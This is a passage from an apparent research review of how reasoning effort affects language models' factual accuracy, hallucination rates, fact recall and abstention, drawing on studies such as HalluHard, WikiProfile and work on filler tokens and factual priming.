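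On biographies, the reasoning model o3 made about four times as many errors per claim as GPT-4o, while GPT-5 thinking made a little over half as many as GPT-5 main. The prompts and the grader were the same, so the presence of reasoning can't explain both results. On the two LongFact sets, GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5 main hardly differed.

Training is the more likely cause. OpenAI describes GPT-5 thinking as the successor to o3 and GPT-5 main as the successor to GPT-4o, and it worked on reducing hallucinations when the GPT-5 models rely on their own knowledge. Lowering the effort setting also doesn't turn GPT-5 thinking into GPT-5 main, since OpenAI says that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is a different model from the one that answers directly in ChatGPT.

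The developer announcement gives factuality results for the reasoning models only at high effort. At that setting, GPT-5 mini, which wrote the LLMpedia articles, had an error rate of 3.5% on biographies. This model can therefore write fairly accurate prose with heavy reasoning, but without a score at minimal effort, we cannot tell whether the reasoning helped.

Browsing affected error rates more than the choice of model did in most comparisons. It cut o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%, and GPT-5 thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%. In a separate sample representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 9.6% of GPT-5 main's. GPT-5 thinking also made more correct claims per response (7.2 compared with 5.9), so its lower error rate didn't come from making fewer claims. The grader's verdicts for that sample matched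 those of human reviewers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI judged that the grader was more often right when they differed.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

One of the pairs that Yao and colleagues tested compares the same model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA and from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA. Given the number of questions, the margin of error is about one point on each test, so only the gain on TriviaQA is clear.

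The best evidence on how turning reasoning on or off affects long answers comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026). *HalluHard* asked models difficult questions about law, research papers and medical guidelines, followed each with two further questions, and required citations throughout. A judge based on GPT-5 mini then looked up the sources for five sampled claims per response. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source was wrong or didn't contain what the model attributed to it. This is much stricter than checking whether a claim is true, since a correct statement with a bad citation fails, so the rates are far higher than LLMpedia's false rates.

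GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 33.5% with it. On research papers it fell from 79.4% to 75.3%, and on medical guidelines it rose from 72.7% to 74.0%. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims. Doubling the variance, as for LLMpedia, gives a margin of error of a little over four points, so only the change on legal questions is clearly larger than noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by 0.7 to 1.5 points in the three subjects when it reasoned, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

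*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without search access, for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The task was deliberately awkward, because the best-known papers on these topics mostly appeared at conferences. The prompt also required every field of every record to be filled in, so the models could not say that they knew of no suitable article. Twenty students searched Google Scholar for the 250 records from each setting.

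| Share of records | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real paper with accurate details, journal or not | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

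(For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, one of Niimi's tables puts the invented papers at 8.8%, but the count of 20 in 250 gives 8.0%.)

With reasoning, both models broke the journal rule far less often, but they distorted the details of real papers more often. For example, a model with reasoning on cited Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an article in an IEEE journal and made up an issue number and pages. Among the records in which GPT-5.2 used a paper from outside a journal, it presented the paper as a journal article in 6% without reasoning and 45% with it. Gemini's share rose from 9% to 33%. These distortions are harder to catch than invented papers, because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper.

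Niimi concludes that the models "trade honest constraint violations for detection-resistant distortions". This describes the errors fairly but omits most of what changed. If the three error categories don't overlap, the records outside them are real journal articles, and their share rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2. Its number of fully accurate records also rose, from 140 to 166, and its increase in invented papers was not statistically significant. Niimi's pessimistic conclusion fits Gemini 3 Flash better, since that model invented twice as many papers at high effort and its fully accurate records fell from 158 to 123.

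LLMpedia's quota of links may have caused some of the extra errors there, since Niimi's results show that a reasoning model may work harder to meet such a demand and distort the facts to do it. But Niimi didn't run the same models without the journal rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the distortion the rule caused.

### The same model at several effort levels

Fan and colleagues also varied the effort level for the legal questions. This is the closest match to the LLMpedia ablation because they used long answers, examined individual claims and kept the model fixed.

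| Model | Effort | Hallucinated claims | Different references cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 improved most when it went from no reasoning to some. Its accuracy changed erratically after that, and the net improvement of 3.1 points from low to high effort is within the margin of error of nearly five points. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't improve beyond low effort, but it wrote more, citing 46% more references at high effort than at low. At the same error rate, a longer answer contains more errors.

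In a larger experiment, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026, *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*) found a clear benefit from high effort. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 scientific papers and asked it for 20 relevant references per paper, again without search. They looked for every reference in bibliographic databases and counted it as verified if the title closely matched, the authors roughly matched and the first author's surname was identical.

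The share of references that were verified rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, a gain of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3). The share that matched nothing fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the share with correct details, such as the year, rose from 61.5% to 71.7%. The verified share rose in every scientific field. Both settings used the same papers and the same number of references, so the choice of subjects and the length of the list can't explain the difference.

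Reasoning may still have improved the score by changing which papers the model cited. Only about 37% of the low-effort references reappeared in the high-effort lists. Mobini and colleagues acknowledge that high effort may have moved the model toward highly cited or better indexed papers, which are easier to remember and verify. Such a shift would help someone who wants real references, but it may not help someone who wants obscure ones. They didn't measure whether the references were relevant. The experiment also lacks reasoning-token counts, although the median reasoning summary grew from 74 words to 248.

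Like Niimi, Mobini and colleagues asked for references from memory, but they didn't restrict the type of publication, so the model could cite whatever it had memorized best. That difference in the task may explain the different results as much as the difference between GPT-5.5 and the older models does.

Several other tests from 2026 varied the effort level on tasks further from ordinary prose, and most found little change:

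- *The Future of Facts* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models could produce facts and how well they could verify them. Moving from low to medium effort left fact production essentially flat at every model size. The large GPT-5.4 model scored 0.45 at both levels. When it checked statements, it accepted more of the correct ones at medium effort but rejected slightly fewer of the incorrect ones.
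- *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated grid, for which the right answers are known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because it did worse on questions about causes.
- *PhantomBench* (2026) asked about things that don't exist. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, although its longer traces often hit the token limit.
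- *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) scored how well models tied individual facts to evidence in material such as video. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 69.7 at minimal effort to 64.4 at high, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.1 points between low and high.

Model size may explain some of the mixed results, but there are exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash got worse with more reasoning in two experiments, as GPT-5 mini did in LLMpedia, whereas the larger Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 improved. A stronger model may be better at noticing doubtful details. However, Claude Opus 4.5, a large model, did not improve beyond low effort, and the small Qwen3-32B improved on TriviaQA. Because the tasks also differ so much, size remains a guess until someone tests small and large models from one family on the same long-form prompts.

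GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these comparisons, which don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 series. Newer models may not behave like older ones, since o3 and GPT-5 thinking differed from each other.

### Does extra reasoning just make the text longer?

A model that reasons more may write a longer answer, and longer answers tend to be less accurate even when no reasoning is involved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* with GPT-4o, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace. They asked it for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and checked each claim against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against Google results. Three of the four researchers also ran the 14-model experiment on reasoning budgets.

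The true rate fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If every hundred words contained about the same number of claims, the true rate in the 400 extra words was 89.5%, so a claim there was nearly twice as likely to be unsupported as one in the 100-word version. For 140 subjects other than people, such as Hendra virus, the true rate fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, one of which was that early errors lead to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o continue from there. The true rate of the second sentence dropped by only half a point, and the rest of the biography was no worse than before. Errors clustered slightly, but only between adjacent claims.

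Another possible cause was the amount of text already written. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, then a 200-word section on their career. The career section was accurate about 92.5% of the time, whether it followed a short section or one of more than 400 words. This is only weak evidence that a long reasoning trace doesn't make the answer after it less accurate, because a trace can run to many thousands of words.

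The remaining explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less reliable details. The test compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split evenly between two parts. The split version was more accurate by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points for every pair of topics. For early life and personal life, 82.5% of claims were true when the model covered one topic at a time and 85.4% when it covered both. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how many facts a model has to find about one topic than on how many words it writes.

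Length could account for some of the gap between QwQ and Qwen 2.5, since QwQ made roughly 60% more claims on LongFact, but probably not most of it. QwQ's true rate was 17 points lower than Qwen 2.5's, while a fivefold increase in length lowered GPT-4o's by only 1.2 points on similar subjects. Length explains DeepSeek-R1's result even less well, because R1 made only slightly more claims than DeepSeek-V3 and fewer of them were supported.

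Whether a comparison should control for length depends on how people use the model. If they leave the length open, the extra claims are an effect of reasoning, and the errors in them should be counted. If they ask for 20 references or a 700-word article, the comparison needs to hold length constant.

In LLMpedia, the true rate fell by an average of 3.6 points, almost as much as GPT-4o lost between 100 and 500 words. The prompt set a target length, so the low-effort articles were probably not several times longer than the minimal-effort ones. But at low effort, GPT-5 mini might have packed more facts about each subject into the same space, and on an obscure subject it would soon have run out of facts it knew well.

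## Does thinking help a model recall facts it has stored?

How soon a model runs out of facts depends on how many it can recall, which may be far fewer than it has stored. In experiments from 2026, reasoning greatly improved recall when models answered short questions. This is the strongest evidence that a larger reasoning budget can make a model more accurate about facts. It is hard to reconcile with the LLMpedia ablation, because GPT-5 mini was tested in both and seemed to benefit from reasoning only on the short questions.

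### Stored facts and recallable facts

A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the answer, or because it stored the answer but can't recall it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates them with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact and used web search to remove ambiguous ones.

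The researchers test whether a model has stored a fact by showing it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact. For example, one passage says that three former members of Friends Again started the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. In another version, the passage ends with a question asking for the name. If the model is right more than half the time on either task, the researchers count the fact as encoded. They keep reasoning off so the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

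The recall test has four questions and no passage. Two ask who the bassist is, in different words, and two reverse the question by asking which band Paterson formed with the others. The model has to be right more than half the time on all four. It takes the test both with and without reasoning. The researchers collected eight responses to every question from 13 models and graded more than four million answers.

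The scoring rules may exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, since encoding requires success on only one of two tasks while recall requires four out of four. Under a more lenient rule that counts only the direct questions, GPT-5 without reasoning still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded. Rewording a question made no significant difference for any model.

### How many facts did reasoning recover?

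The table shows percentages of all facts for eight of the 13 models. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly but could recall with reasoning.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but never recalled | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
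| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered the fact in 40% to 65% of those failures. It recovered a smaller share in GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step. When a model hadn't encoded a fact, reasoning rarely produced it.

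These figures don't subtract the facts that a model knew without reasoning but not with it. Calderon and colleagues note that there were some, so the net improvement is smaller than the table suggests, though they describe the difference as slight. The label "without reasoning" may also be inaccurate for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers say they set effort to zero, but these two models apparently don't support that setting, so they probably ran at minimal effort. If so, the GPT-5 mini row shows the gain from minimal effort to the model's default. The LLMpedia ablation also starts from minimal effort.

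The newest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. WikiProfile results don't yet exist for any Claude model or for the GPT-6 series.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Reasoning improved recall most for the facts that the model was least able to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by page views and compared the least popular fifth with the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by a further 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

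However, reasoning recovered a smaller share of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall directly (about 55%) than of the popular ones (about 73%). Rare facts gained more points because the model had failed on more of them to begin with. For someone generating articles about obscure subjects, the recovery rate is less encouraging than the gain in points.

Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. Reversed questions seem to be harder because the model has to produce the name. When models could pick the answer from four options, they did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better.

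In six of the reasoning-trained models, including GPT-5 mini, reasoning increased both the number of questions the model got right at least once in eight tries and the number it got right nearly every time. More varied answers could explain the first increase, since a correct one would turn up more often by luck, but luck wouldn't make a model right consistently. In the larger Gemma 3 models, step-by-step prompting raised the first number and lowered the second, as one would expect if it mostly added variety.

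Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, found a similar contrast between two small models that answered questions with a few related facts in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, which has built-in reasoning, improved from 50.9% to 60.1% on TriviaQA when it reasoned. Qwen2.5-7B, which has no built-in reasoning and was prompted to work step by step, went from 51.6% to 51.2%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that training for reasoning caused the difference.

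### Counting attempts with pass@k

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the improvement. They switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, using 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified (a corrected subset of SimpleQA) and EntityQuestions (which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"). Two of the researchers had also worked on WikiProfile, so the projects aren't fully independent.

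Their main measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose that two of 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%. Pass@10 is 19%, pass@50 is 75%, and pass@100 is 100%. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore have a high pass@k, because the measure gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the sample and ignores the wrong ones. It is meant to show what a model could produce, not what a user would get.

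Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the improvement often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model reach answers it would otherwise almost never produce, even in 100 attempts.

The Qwen result may be somewhat inflated because the sampling settings differed with reasoning on and off. Following the developer's recommendations, the researchers had the model draw each token from the most likely options covering 95% of the probability when reasoning was on, but only 80% when it was off. The stricter cutoff removes unlikely answers, which a large k is meant to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with reasoning, and its sampling settings were the same in both conditions.

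Breaking a hard question into steps can't explain much of the gain from reasoning. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified ask for a single fact. Reasoning didn't help more on the complex questions, although there were too few of them to compare precisely.

### A reasoning trace with nothing in it

*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a question about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Answering it requires no calculation or deduction, so it isn't obvious how a reasoning trace could help. One possibility is that extra tokens help regardless of what they say, because each gives the network another place to compute intermediate results before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect.

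To test it, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy with a single answer.

| Reasoning trace | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

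To test whether the model performs better in reasoning mode whatever the trace contains, the researchers kept that mode but wrote "Let me think." only once. The long filler did consistently better than the single sentence, so its length must have helped. For the Pennington question, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong with the single sentence. It gave the correct year, 2018, with either the long filler or its own reasoning. Its own trace only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out.

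The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. Even if the model had answered all of those correctly, the filler would account for about 60% of the gain in accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. At larger values of k, filler did clearly worse than real reasoning. The content of the trace therefore seems to matter most for answers that the model seldom finds, and less for its usual first answer.

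On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the text reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The researchers measured this as an average of the relative gains in pass@k for k from 1 to 100, weighted by k. About half of the weight falls on values of k above 70, so the peak mostly reflects whether a correct answer appears somewhere in dozens of attempts. It isn't a recommended reasoning budget for a model that answers once, and a real reasoning trace of the same length might have a different effect.

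### The tenth king of Nepal

The content of a trace can help as well. Gekhman and colleagues read the traces and found few logical steps but many facts related to the question. They suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, and named this effect factual priming.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. To find out whether the list had helped, the researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning trace and removed the one that gave the answer. They then turned reasoning off and put the remaining facts, including the first nine kings, into the prompt. The model answered correctly again. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king instead.

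The example is only partly convincing because the list may have done more than prime a memory. Malla is the name of earlier dynasties, so a list of nine Shah kings also clarified which line of kings the question meant. Repeating the procedure on both sets of questions provides better evidence. The researchers removed facts that merely restated the question and facts that identified either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. The remaining facts still raised pass@k well above the level with meaningless text, whether reasoning was on or off. On EntityQuestions, using the short list as the reasoning trace worked as well as using the full trace.

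Some of the remaining facts still mentioned the answer in another context, which could have given it away. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but didn't disappear. The benefit of priming therefore doesn't come only from hints, though hints may account for part of it.

Ying and colleagues tested a related idea by training one copy of a model to write linking facts for a second, unchanged copy. With those facts, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of questions that each require several facts rose from 26.4% to 33.2%. This is weaker evidence for priming because a linking fact can itself supply the missing answer.

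Priming is risky because the model can invent the facts it writes down, and traces with invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

### Do models already reason well about facts?

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where the useful steps differ from those that help with recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether such models reason as well as they could when recalling facts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with an empty reasoning trace, with ordinary reasoning, and with the added instruction to "think step-by-step". Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches.

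| Model and questions | Empty trace | Ordinary reasoning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | – | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | – | 57.0 | 58.1 |

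A fourth model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than one point from reasoning, perhaps because it had stored too little to recall. The first step is large for GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo, but the researchers forced these models to answer with empty traces. Models that normally reason before every answer may do badly without a trace for reasons unrelated to memory. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison has less of this problem because their models have a built-in switch that turns reasoning on or off.

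The instruction added only 0.8 points on average. Ma and Hewitt conclude from this that models don't reason about facts as well as they could, since the same instruction lowered three of the four models' scores in mathematics. The conclusion is plausible, but a gain this small is little evidence of how much the models could improve. They found more room for improvement by training GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, which raised its TriviaQA score to 70.0% while the average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens.

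Before that training, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged 41 tokens when it answered a TriviaQA question correctly and 174 when it didn't. The model probably wrote more when it couldn't find the answer, so the difference doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors. For the same reason, a simple correlation between length and accuracy can't show whether a larger budget helps.

Training can also help a model recall stored facts without a reasoning trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer directly, without reasoning, using questions that shared no facts with the test. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. The untrained models could usually produce the same answers given enough attempts, so the training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall. Prompting the untrained models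 to reason step by step helped less, and did so inconsistently.

### Why better recall may not make prose more accurate

GPT-5 mini recalled many more WikiProfile facts when it reasoned. In LLMpedia, however, a smaller share of the same model's claims could be confirmed with Wikipedia when its reasoning budget went from minimal to low. Both results can be right, because a WikiProfile question determines which fact the model must recall, while a model writing an LLMpedia article chooses what to mention and can leave out anything doubtful.

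To test a model on 16 facts about a minor composer, someone could ask about each fact or have the model write an article and choose which of the facts to include.

| | Correct if asked about all 16 | Facts stated in the article | Correct in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 9 (56%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| More reasoning | 13 (81%) | 16 | 13 (81%) |

The extra reasoning raised the model's score on the questions by 25 points and lowered the article's accuracy by nine points. In the article, the model states four more true facts and two more false ones. On the questions, it would have got all of those facts wrong without the extra reasoning, so each correct answer is a gain. New details lower an article's share of true claims whenever they are less reliable than the text already there. LLMpedia's articles had a true rate of about 90% at minimal effort without a fact sheet, so even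 adding details that were 80% accurate would have lowered it.

The idea that reasoning models write this way is untested. The closest evidence comes from research on response length, where Zhao and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, without any reasoning, included "more speculative details" as its texts grew longer. A model that has just recalled a dozen uncertain details might use them in place of safer ones, and so include more speculation without writing a longer article.

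Another hypothesis is that reasoning helps less when a model writes an encyclopedia article, because the text it has already written could serve as both buffer and priming. By the third paragraph, the model has produced hundreds of tokens and many related facts. WikiProfile offers some indirect support. GPT-5 mini could supply 83% of the facts without extra reasoning when it continued a Wikipedia passage or answered a question about it, but only 44% when it was given only the questions. The two figures use different standards, and the passages were real Wikipedia text, not the model's own writing, so the true difference for an article could be much smaller.

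This second hypothesis could explain why reasoning would help less in prose, but not why it would do harm. It also has to explain why LLMpedia's fact sheets improved the articles when the model could have primed itself as it wrote. A list of plain facts may be better priming than what GPT-5 mini writes in its hidden trace.

Combining several facts in one answer can also reduce accuracy, even when the model doesn't choose which facts to include. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models about 3,000 facts, first one at a time and then in groups of five. Almost all the models did worse on the groups. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, although the later questions may also have been harder. A correct answer was more likely after a run of correct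 ones and less likely after a run of errors. The researchers interpreted this as errors causing more errors, but some topics are easier than others, which would produce the same pattern.

Their design would be a good starting point for testing the hypotheses. A researcher could ask GPT-5 mini about the same facts in single questions, in groups of five questions, and in a request for an article it was free to plan, each at minimal and medium effort. Comparing the articles would show which facts the model left out at minimal effort but included at medium, and how many of those it got wrong.

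## Does longer thinking make a model answer when it should abstain?

Recall tests give credit for correct answers and usually score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. For a reader, "I don't know" is better than a wrong date. In a study of 14 models by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy stayed mostly flat with longer reasoning, and several models gave wrong answers to questions they had declined to answer with less reasoning.

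### Fourteen models and three sets of questions

The models worked closed-book on three sets of questions. The researchers sampled 800 questions from SimpleQA (for example, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010). Another 600 came from FACTS Parametric, whose questions are closer to what people type into a search engine ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require several facts at once (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

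The researchers ran GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini at low and high. They set token budgets for the two Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 4, with a maximum of 4,096 tokens for Claude. For the other five models (two Qwen3 models and three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1), they used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

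Longer reasoning hardly improved accuracy for most of the models. Accuracy stayed almost the same for o4-mini on all three sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its average reasoning length nearly tripled. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, and stopped improving at 2,048. Their early gains came mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

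The hallucination ratio changed much more. These are the largest changes on SimpleQA that the study reports, in percentage points:

| Model | Change with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

With 800 questions, the margin of error on such a change is four to five points if the two runs are independent. It is probably a little smaller here because both runs used the same questions. The four largest increases are therefore unlikely to be chance, but Grok-3 mini's decrease on SimpleQA could be. Grok-3 mini also had decreases of 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved on all three sets but still gave more wrong answers than similar open-weight models such as Qwen3-8B.

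### More attempts, more errors

As the product of answer rate and error rate, the hallucination ratio can rise because a model attempts more questions, gets more of its attempts wrong, or both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a small reasoning budget and again with a large one:

| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Answer rate × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.40 × 37.5% = 15% |
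| More reasoning | 60 | 27 | 33 | 0.60 × 55% = 33% |

The model answers 20 more questions, which adds two right answers and 18 wrong ones to its totals. Its error rate on the questions it answers rises to 55%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning spoiled any of the earlier answers. If the model gave the same answers as before to the original 40 questions, it got 18 of the 20 new ones wrong, and those alone account for the increase.

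To tell these cases apart, Zhao and colleagues followed individual questions from one reasoning level to another. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new wrong answers were on questions that it had declined at low effort. On the other two sets, the share was above 85%. The wrong answers that went away with more reasoning also mostly became abstentions. At high effort, Grok-3 mini declined 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions that it no longer got wrong, and answered the rest correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share declined was 88.8%.

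These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers that could become errors. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B answered 3.3% of SimpleQA correctly and declined 66.7%, so abstentions made up 95% of its responses that weren't wrong. If reasoning had turned those responses into errors at random, about 95% of the new errors would still have replaced abstentions. The totals are better evidence. The correct, wrong and declined shares add up to 100%, so if gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers rose by 25 points while its accuracy barely moved, its abstentions must have fallen by about 25 points.

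Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes abstained at small budgets because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. When asked for the amount of a bail bond set in 2006, it used up a 256-token budget while still planning how to find the figure, and abstained. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and answered $2 million, but the correct amount was $3,000.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to answer before finishing its reasoning, and a larger budget helped it. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and guessed Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson. Of the FRAMES questions it got wrong at the smaller budget but not at the larger one, it answered 71.5% correctly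 at the larger budget.

Zhao and colleagues do not establish why longer reasoning makes many models abstain less often, but they saw gpt-oss-20b grow more confident in its early guesses as it made up support for them.

### The step from no reasoning to some

All of these comparisons are between different amounts of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help, and they tested six models with reasoning on and off. The table shows their SimpleQA results for five of those models as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

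| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0 | 82.4 | 2.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 22.1 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 tokens | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 68.2 |
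| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 tokens | 25.9 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 95.3 |
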